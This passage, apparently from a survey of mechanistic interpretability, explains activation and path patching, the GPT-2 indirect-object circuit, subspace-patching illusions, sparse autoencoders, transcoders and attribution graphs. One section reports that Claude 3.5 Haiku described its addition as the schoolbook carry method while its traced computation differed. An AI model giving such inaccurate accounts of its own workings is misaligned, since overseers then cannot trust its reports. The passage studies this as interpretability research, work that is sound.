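$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{altered}}}{D_{\text{clean}}-D_{\text{altered}}}=\frac{2+1}{3+1}=0.75 .$$

Replacing that one activation restored three quarters of the name's effect, a score of 0.75. Repeating this for every head and MLP shows where the effect passes through the network. The scores needn't add up to 1, because if one head only passes on what an earlier head wrote, both can score 0.75.

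*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) favors logit differences over probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Logit differences can also mislead, since a patch that merely damages the model until it has no preference between the pronouns moves $D$ from −1 to 0, which counts as a recovery of 0.25. Looking at the two logits separately helps catch this.

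### Necessity and sufficiency

Copying a clean activation into the altered run tests whether it is enough to restore the clean behaviour. Copying an altered activation into the clean run tests whether the model needs the original one. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these tests can give different results. Suppose heads A and B both bring a gender cue from the name to the last position. If the model prefers "she" only when both heads supply the cue, each head is necessary but not sufficient. If the cue from one head is enough, either head is sufficient and neither is necessary.

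| What the model needs | Clean A copied into the altered run | Altered A copied into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | No effect | Preference for "she" disappears |
| Either A or B | Preference for "she" returns | No effect |

If an auditor disabled one head at a time in the model that needs only one cue, no head would appear to matter, even though the name determines the pronoun. A sufficiency test can also mislead, because a component late in the network may have received everything the earlier ones computed. Restoring that component alone can bring back the behaviour without showing where the computation happened.

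### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures how the model's output changes. The result depends on what replaces the contribution. Suppose one number in a head's output is 6 for women's names and 4 for men's. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which removes the gender difference but also the constant part of about 5 that later layers may rely on. Mean ablation sets it to the average, 5, which removes only the variation. Resampled ablation inserts the value from a run on another input, such as the 4 from a man's application. This is the same operation as the necessity test above.

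Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend replacing activations with ones from a chosen second prompt. The researcher then controls what changes, and the activations stay closer to values the model normally produces.

### Patching a single path

A replaced activation affects every later component, so ordinary patching can't show whether a head acts on the output directly or through another head. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to separate these routes. It built on work by Vig and colleagues, who brought causal mediation analysis to language models in 2020 to study gender bias (see "Studies of gender and race inside the model").

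To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, the researcher replaces its output and holds every other head at its value from the original run. Any resulting change in the logits may have passed through MLPs, which the method recomputes, but not through another head. To measure the effect of head A through head B, the researcher first computes the input B would receive if only A changed. The researcher then runs the model on the original prompt, gives B that input, and recomputes everything after B.

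### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small chooses the next word after a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated prompts from 15 templates and 100 first names. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

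Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. For the altered prompts they used three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 had a large positive effect on the logit difference, and all three attended mostly to "Mary". To check that these heads copy names, they multiplied the vectors at name tokens by each head's $W_{OV}$ and then by the unembedding matrix. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads name movers.

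Next they asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". They patched the paths into the name movers' queries and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that affect them. They then patched the paths into those four heads and found earlier heads that contribute. The finished circuit contains 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
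| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Look back from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repetition from what the previous token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Bring the signal to the last position and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
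| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The signal from the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) might identify the repeated name or the position where that name first appeared. To find out which, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from other prompts. When the replacement kept the repeated name but reversed the order of the first two names, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". When it kept the positions but came from a prompt with random names, the difference fell only to 2.45. The heads therefore pass on mainly the position and, to a lesser extent, the name itself. This is a computational explanation, since scoring the input words could not reveal whether the model passes on a position or a name.

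### How complete the circuit is

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit's faithfulness by mean-ablating every head outside it. They took the averages from prompts with three different names, because averages over the original prompts would have preserved the information that a name is repeated. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers did about as well, so this test couldn't show which circuit was more complete.

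A completeness test removes the same set of heads, $K$, from both the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$. If $F$ is the average logit difference, then

$$\big|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\big|$$

should be small for every choice of $K$ within the circuit. With 26 heads there are about 67 million choices, too many to try. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps. A search for the worst sets, however, found one with a gap of 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit is therefore a good account of normal operation and an incomplete account of what the model can do when parts are missing.

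The explanation also led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" in the middle raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

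They didn't explain the MLPs. Removing any one of them after the first had little effect, but removing all of them after the first made the model unable to do the task.

Later studies, which Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, review, have corrected the idea of a single circuit for the task. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found in 2024 that the circuit fails systematically on certain ordinary inputs, which an average score had hidden. Franco and colleagues reported in 2026 that different sentence templates lead to different circuits in GPT-2 small and two other models. A name mover can keep its general role across templates while the signals inside it are entirely different. The task itself is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it partly because GPT-2 small gets some prompts wrong, about a fifth of them in that study's run.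 (The 99.3% above compares only the two names.)

### Components that take over

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their role. The eight with the largest effect are the backup name movers in the table. Judged by this ablation alone, the heads that normally write the answer would have seemed almost irrelevant. Wang and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to cope with missing parts because of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, but they didn't test this.

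Heimersheim and Nanda reply that such compensation is usually partial. They cite work by McGrath and colleagues in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, leaving about 30% visible. That is reassuring in general, but it would not have helped much with the name movers, where only 5% remained. Path patching handles the problem better because it holds the other heads fixed, which stops the backups from responding. That is how researchers first found the name movers.

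Suppose a head carries gender information from "Maria" to the adjective in her summary. If ablating the head doesn't change the adjective, another head may have compensated for the loss. The result would not show that the ablated head had no effect in the normal run, let alone that the name had none.

### The choice of altered prompt

Patching finds only the components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a sentence in which the names appear in the order John, Mary, John. Changing the order to John, Mary, Mary alters both the identity and the position of the indirect object, while changing it to Mary, John, Mary alters only the identity. A head that carries only the position would therefore show up in the first comparison but not the second.

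An attention head that matters when "Thomas" replaces "Maria", but not when "Anna" does, is a better candidate for carrying information about gender than one that matters in both cases. Neither swap would reveal a head that detects that the text is a job application, though the output may also depend on that head. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for finding components and a wide range of prompts for confirming that a circuit includes everything it should.

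### The illusion in subspace patching

A head's whole output contains many properties at once, so researchers often replace only the part that lies along one direction $v$, a vector of length 1. To patch from input A into input B, they compute

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v .$$

Even if the output changes as though the property had changed, the model may not store the property along $v$. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this using a network with three internal numbers. For an input $x$ these are $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second number plus the third, so the network returns $x$. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second can affect the output but is always 0, so only the third carries $x$ to the output.

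Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch from a run on 5 along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which combines the two idle numbers. The internal state changes from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\times 2+1=5$, the same as in a normal run on 5. The patch produces this output without changing the third number, the one the network normally uses. Instead, the difference in the first number between the two runs makes the second number nonzero, which creates a route from input to output that is never active in a normal run.

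Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They searched for a direction in the eighth layer's MLP that would make the model behave as if the names had changed places. Patching along it reduced the logit difference by 46.7% on average, but replacing the MLP's entire activation did not reduce it at all. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. By contrast, patching along a direction in the residual stream reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, typically reversing the model's preference, and by 127.5% after the same correction.

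These checks partly address the problem, and Makelov and colleagues do not reject subspace patching altogether. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion, which gives some support to the J-lens swaps described in the previous section. They also point out that the labels in their small example are somewhat arbitrary, because different axes for the three numbers would make the illusory direction look like the real one. In a transformer, the corresponding change of axes would have to mix the activations of separate components, so the distinction between illusory and real directions is harder to dismiss.

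### Finding a fact and editing it

The illusion may explain why edits to a fact stored in a model can work even in layers where activation patching had not located the fact, as Hase, Bansal, Kim and Ghandeharioun reported in 2023. They were testing a method from 2022, when Meng and colleagues used a form of activation patching to locate where a model recalls a fact, such as the city in which a landmark stands, and then changed the fact with a small edit to the weights of an MLP. The 2022 work suggested that patching shows where to edit, but Hase and colleagues concluded that it does not.

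Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit has approximately the same effect as patching along one direction. The edit can therefore change the model's output through a pathway the model didn't previously use, whether or not the layer stores the fact. If a developer edits a layer and the model no longer prefers "he" for surgeons, the edit may be useful, but it doesn't show that the preference came from that layer.

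### Automated circuit search

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand, and ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, automates the work. It treats heads and MLPs as the nodes of a graph, with an edge wherever one component reads what another has written. Starting from the full graph, it takes each edge in turn and replaces the activation it carries with the one from an altered prompt. If the model's output probabilities stay within a chosen distance $\tau$ of the original, ACDC deletes the edge. A larger $\tau$ gives a smaller and less faithful circuit.

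The search is slow, since a model with 410 million parameters already has 80,581 edges. Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate. If $a$ is an activation in the run on one prompt and $a'$ its value in the run on the other, then

$$\text{effect of the replacement} \approx (a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial D}{\partial a} .$$

A single gradient calculation provides the estimate for every component at once. But it assumes that $D$ changes in a straight line between the two values, so it can miss a component for the same reason that a gradient can miss an important word. ("Tests of the methods on models whose workings are known" compares the accuracy of these searches.)

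### Whether circuits carry over

A circuit found on one set of prompts is of limited use if it does not hold on others. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposed using the stability of a model's circuits across inputs to measure how well the model generalises. Makou and colleagues tested stability directly on a copying task. The model reads five unrelated words, a target word and ten more words, then the first five again, and should produce the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were, and used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

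The circuits looked different but worked almost equally well on other words. In the largest model, two circuits found with equally common words had, on average, only 38.5% of their combined edges in common. For words of different frequency the figure was 36.6%. Yet the circuits averaged 88% accuracy on words like those used to find them and 86% on other words. Transfer was weaker in one direction, with circuits from common words reaching 71.7% on rare ones. Much of the difference between circuits came from the search itself, which keeps one of several interchangeable routes. ("Mathematical results on the limits of explanation" asks when such differences are unavoidable.)

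Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of scoring circuits overstates their accuracy. Researchers often keep all the outgoing connections of every selected component, including those the search excluded. For the connections shared by every condition, this raised accuracy from 0.12–0.62, depending on the model, to 0.51–0.99. The 87% for the indirect object circuit is also a lenient score, because Wang and colleagues removed whole heads and left the connections among the rest intact.

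The type of ablation mattered just as much. In the largest model, adding the edges found for only one set of words to the shared edges raised accuracy by 0.756 under resampled ablation, 0.141 under mean ablation and 0.004 under zero ablation.

Evidence from larger models is less encouraging about new prompts. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied 13 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model the same addition and subtraction problems in digits, such as "44 + 22 =", and in English, Spanish and Italian words. They used attribution patching, with plus and minus signs swapped in the altered prompts, to identify the 1% of MLP units that mattered most in each format.

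| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the circuit for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

The overlap is the number of shared units divided by the number of units in either circuit, so most of each circuit was not shared, even for English. Models with more overlap did better on the English problems, with a correlation of 0.75. Within a model, answers that made little use of the digit circuit were almost always wrong, while those that used it more were more likely to be right, though far from certain to be. de Varda and colleagues confirmed with actual patching that the gradient estimate had not created this link.

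However, the uncertainty in Llama-3.1-8B's next-token probabilities predicted correctness in Spanish better than use of the circuit did, explaining 20.4% of the variation compared with 5.3%. In English the two were nearly equal. Unlike the name movers, the units have no known roles. The experiment can show that two formats use some of the same units, but de Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot infer what those units compute.

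## Reconstructions of the computation from learned features

The MLP units that de Varda and colleagues traced through arithmetic problems had no known roles, and researchers who study single units often can't tell what they do. They usually label a neuron, one of the pattern detectors in an MLP, by collecting the texts that activate it most, but these texts often have nothing obvious in common. In the best-known example, a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and for several years most of them accepted the same explanation.

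### Superposition

A network may need to represent more features than it has neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), which searched language models for the neurons behind more than 100 features of text, notes that features and neurons then cannot match one-to-one. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network learns to fit in the extra features by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap.

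Take two neurons and three features, say French text, nursing and chess, with the directions

$$v_1=(1,0),\qquad v_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad v_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

For a French text, the neurons take the values (1, 0). If a later layer computes a dot product for each feature and replaces negative results with zero, it correctly gets 1 for French and 0 for the other two. For a French text about nursing, the state is $v_1+v_2$, and the later layer gets only ½ for each. This works well only if the features seldom occur together, which is true of most pairs of topics. Someone who studied the neurons one at a time would be confused, because the first changes with all three topics and the second is positive for nursing and negative for chess.

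The number of directions that can be nearly at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer with a few thousand neurons could represent far more features than it has neurons. If it does, neurons are the wrong units to study, and researchers first have to find the directions that represent features.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find these directions. It converts an activation $h$ into a list $f$ of feature strengths, then rebuilds the activation from the list:

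$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The list is usually many times longer than $h$, and column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of feature $j$. In the standard version, the columns have length one and training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j .$$

The squared distance encourages accurate reconstruction, and the sum encourages the use of few features. Without the sum, a state could have several equally good reconstructions. For example, the state (1, 0) equals $v_1$, but it also equals $2v_1+v_2+v_3$, in which French, nursing and chess are all active. Both reconstructions are exact, but their penalties are $\lambda$ and $4\lambda$, so training favors the one with only French.

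The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths. When the state is exactly $v_1$, the loss is $(1-f_1)^2+\lambda f_1$, which is lowest at $f_1=1-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.2$, the SAE gives a strength of 0.9 when the true value is 1. Later designs use penalties that shrink strong features less.

An SAE describes an activation, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder has the same form but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. It can therefore replace the MLP, and a researcher can follow the computation through its features.

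Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from Anthropic, use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $h'_\ell$ is the input to the MLP at layer $\ell$ and $y_\ell$ is its output, then

$$f_\ell=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}h'_\ell),\qquad \hat y_\ell=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}f_{\ell'} .$$

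JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The loss is

$$\mathcal L=\sum_\ell\|\hat y_\ell-y_\ell\|^2+\lambda\sum_\ell\sum_i\tanh\!\big(c\,\|D_{\ell,i}\|\,f_{\ell,i}\big),$$

where $D_{\ell,i}$ is all of a feature's output vectors joined end to end and $c$ is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very strong feature costs hardly more than a moderately strong one, and the penalty roughly counts the active features.

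Letting each feature write to multiple layers makes explanations shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a separate transcoder at each layer produced a chain of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with features in the first layer, but the original model may build up the concept in stages. The layer-by-layer version also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer version can't show.

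### From a prompt to an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Replacing all the MLPs with these features gives a "replacement model". The best replacement for the small model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

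Matching the original model's output half the time isn't enough to explain a particular output, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention weights and normalization factors, and hold both fixed. They also add an error term at each layer and position, equal to the difference between the MLP's true output and its reconstruction. The local replacement model then gives exactly the original's output, but only because the error terms make up the difference, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way.

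Once attention is frozen, features affect each other only through multiplication and addition. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=f_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $w_{s\to t}$ sums all the routes from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the attention heads' $W_{OV}$ matrices, without passing through another feature. The value of $t$ before the threshold is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose "Texas" has a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 on "say Austin", "say a capital" has a strength of 3 and a weight of 0.4, and an error term adds 0.3. "Say Austin" then receives $2+1.2+0.3=3.5$, and the graph shows how much came from each source. Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so nobody can trace what caused them.

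Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which parts to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and scale each node's incoming edges to sum to one. If $P$ is the resulting matrix, the total influence of every node on every other is

$$B=P+P^2+P^3+\cdots=(I-P)^{-1}-I,$$

where $P^2$ covers paths of two steps, $P^3$ paths of three, and so on. They keep the nodes and edges that most influence the output. The default setting removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of what the graph explained. The result can still contain hundreds of nodes, so researchers group related features by hand into "supernodes". Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no automated method was good enough.

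The graph describes the local replacement model and is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers inhibit a group of features in the original model, typically by reversing the sign of their contribution, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. The procedure holds some layers at chosen values, which guarantees part of the agreement, so changes in the output are better evidence than changes in other features. These tests also keep the attention weights fixed.

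Across many pairs of features, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The predictions were reasonable one layer after an intervention, but their errors grew with each further layer.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might identify Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

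In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, the word "capital" activates features that make the model name a capital, and these two groups of features together activate "say Austin". The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features and had little effect on the Texas features. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Some replacement features that did not represent US states also worked, but the researchers had to make them stronger.

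The swap is good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step. Scoring the words of the prompt could show that "Dallas" and "capital" mattered, but it couldn't reveal this step because "Texas" isn't in the prompt. The direct route may still contribute to the answer in a normal run, since the experiment shows only that the route through the state is strong enough to override it.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

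Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. The graph shows two sets of features working in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum, with features such as "add something near 57" leading to "the sum is near 92". The other computes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates "the sum ends in 5". The two results together determine the answer.

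The features for combinations of digits act like entries in a table, and Ameisen and colleagues explain why some such step is necessary. Before its threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers $a$ and $b$ has a value of the form $u(a)+v(b)$. Suppose a single feature could detect that a sum is 5, so that it was active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Since

$$[u(1)+v(4)]+[u(2)+v(3)]=[u(1)+v(3)]+[u(2)+v(4)],$$

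it would also have to be active for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4, which are 4 and 6. No single feature can therefore detect a sum directly from the two numbers. The model first has to recognise particular combinations, and a later feature can then collect the ones with the same result.

The intervention results mostly matched the graph. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning would predict. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

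Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method schools teach. The researchers traced the answer in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. Their explanation for the mismatch is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned its actual method by predicting the right number. This case is stronger evidence against a model's account of itself than an explanation that left out a reason would be, because it compares the account with a tested description of the computation.

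The digit features are also active outside arithmetic. One text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year, 1995. Since the journal's numbering effectively starts from 1959, this requires adding 36 to 59. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

Even for addition, the labels were hard to get right. When the team plotted each feature's activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, they found mistakes in labels they had based on example texts alone. For example, they had taken the feature for 6 and 9 to mean "the sum ends in 5". Researchers cannot check features labelled "confident" or "well qualified" against every possible case in this way.

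### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the findings cover only a small part of what the model did. In a study of rhyming poems, for instance, they found features for the planned last word of a line before the model began writing the line, but only in about half the poems. Either the model didn't plan the lines in the other poems, or the transcoder had no features for the planned words.

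Frozen attention causes many of the failures. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" occurred earlier, but not that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because option B carried a "correct answer" signal, but not how the model had identified the right option. A name could also affect a summary by changing which parts of the application the heads attend to, and the graph would not show this. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by explaining attention weights through pairs of features and adding these explanations to the graph.

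A feature can also matter because it is inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and features for familiar people suppress them. An ordinary graph shows only active features, so it can't show that the model answered because these features were suppressed. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the invented "Michael Batkin". Pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name would allow the same comparison, but it would reveal only the differences those names produce.

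Lindsey and colleagues write that a safety audit that uses their method and finds no problem is only very modest evidence that none exists, because the method could easily have missed the relevant computation. The same applies to a graph with no path from "Maria" to "pleasant".

### Objections to learned features

The most basic objection is that the features do not fully reconstruct the model's computation. For the largest transcoder on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the normalized error was 21.7%, with an average of 235 active features per token. For the small model, the error was 11.5%, with an average of 88 active features. Ameisen and colleagues reply that the error nodes at least show how much is missing. In one prompt, which disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and nobody could trace why the model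 refused. Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but the researchers found that they also make features narrower and can worsen predictions of the size of an intervention's effect.

Narrow features are themselves a problem. In feature splitting, a dictionary divides one concept among several specific features. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. In feature absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs, so the general feature represents something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles".

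The sparsity penalty makes absorption more likely. Suppose the state for "Maria" is the sum of two directions at right angles, one for women in general and one for this name, each with a strength of 1. Two separate features add $2\lambda$ to the loss under the standard penalty. A single feature that points halfway between them needs a strength of $\sqrt2$, so it adds about $1.41\lambda$ and reconstructs the state equally well. The dictionary may therefore learn a "Maria" feature that includes her gender and a "woman" feature that does not activate when the name is Maria. An auditor who saw that the "woman" feature was inactive would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented her gender.

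Grouping features into supernodes fixes some of this but requires more human judgement. Researchers have also proposed "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which learn nested dictionaries so that general and specific features can coexist.

Dictionaries also depend on chance. Before training, software sets an autoencoder's parameters to random numbers, and a different random seed leads to different features. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on the same data from Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of them. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the known failures of SAEs, together with duplicate features and "dead" ones that are never active. One can reply that each dictionary may contain a different sample of the model's real features, or divide the same concepts at different points, as two good maps may draw different districts.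 Either way, a researcher can't treat a dictionary as a complete list of what the model represents. (SAEs also find readable features in models with random weights, which "Tests of the methods on models whose workings are known" discusses.)

A feature may also not have the effect its label suggests. The May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes two features that both respond to the word "green" and raise the probability of similar words. When the model answered a question about the colour of grass, inhibiting the first feature changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the second changed nothing. The second feeds into features for the numerical colour codes that programmers use. When the question asked for the code for green, inhibiting it changed the answer to the code for blue.

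The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked it to pick the one in each group that affected the answer. They scored its rankings from 0, with the right feature first, to 1, with the right feature last, so random rankings would average 0.5. When Claude saw only the texts that activate each feature, it scored 0.457. The score improved to 0.355 when it also saw the words that each feature promotes and the later features it connects to. The experiment is small and Anthropic presents it as preliminary, but it suggests that the texts that activate a feature, which are the standard basis for labelling it, are a poor guide to whether the model uses that feature for a given answer.

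In work reported in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were missing from the training data. Ordinary linear probes on the activations did this almost perfectly. Probes that could use only a few SAE features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, and training the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team then made basic research on SAEs a lower priority (see "Interpretability in the study of deployed models").

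Defenders of SAEs can answer that a dictionary may reveal something nobody had thought to probe for. Lindsey and colleagues make this argument for their own method, saying that coming up with the right hypothesis is often harder than testing it. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't fully address the result, because if SAE features were the units in which the model represents harmful intent, a few of them should have been enough to detect it.

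Finding something unexpected also takes work, because a short conversation can contain thousands of feature activations, many of them about syntax. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an SAE that reconstructs the average activation over a whole conversation turn. When the model wrongly named 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the new SAE's strongest feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, chose the new features as the better description of a turn 77% of the time. But the new features were less specific. Given the features of one turn, the judge identified the turn among ten candidates 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary SAE.

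### Training models to have simpler circuits

Another response is to train a model whose computation is easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore connects to only a few others, which makes it harder for training to spread a concept across many neurons.

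The team compared these models with ordinary ones on 20 simple tasks, removing as many components as they could while keeping performance at a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar overall loss. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse model, one neuron detects any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Unlike an attribution graph, this explanation shows why the head attends to the opening mark.

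Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and theirs were far less capable than the models companies deploy. A clear circuit in a small sparse model also doesn't show how an ordinary model does the same task. They began to address this by training maps between the activations of an ordinary model and those of a sparse one, so that a change in the sparse model can be carried over to the ordinary one.

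### The claim that neurons were readable all along

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the American start-up Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that ordinary networks don't need this treatment. He disputes evidence he helped produce. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons, which they took as an example of superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right shape.

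Cammarata also reinterprets the neuron that responds to cats and cars. A cat's face and the front of a car both have a pointed, V-shaped outline, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces. He calls the general pattern recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires related meanings one after another during training. In one language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. On this account, a neuron's meanings are connected even when the examples that activate it most strongly look unrelated.

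The essay attributes much of the remaining confusion about InceptionV1 to its architecture. When researchers first studied the model, they could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata trained a version with the same size and data but later architectural improvements, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B. When the positive and negative sides of each neuron are counted separately, about 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures aren't directly comparable. A closer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7% figure. According to Hindustan Times'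 *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons. The network hasn't changed, so the difference comes from better tools and a different standard for what counts as one meaning.

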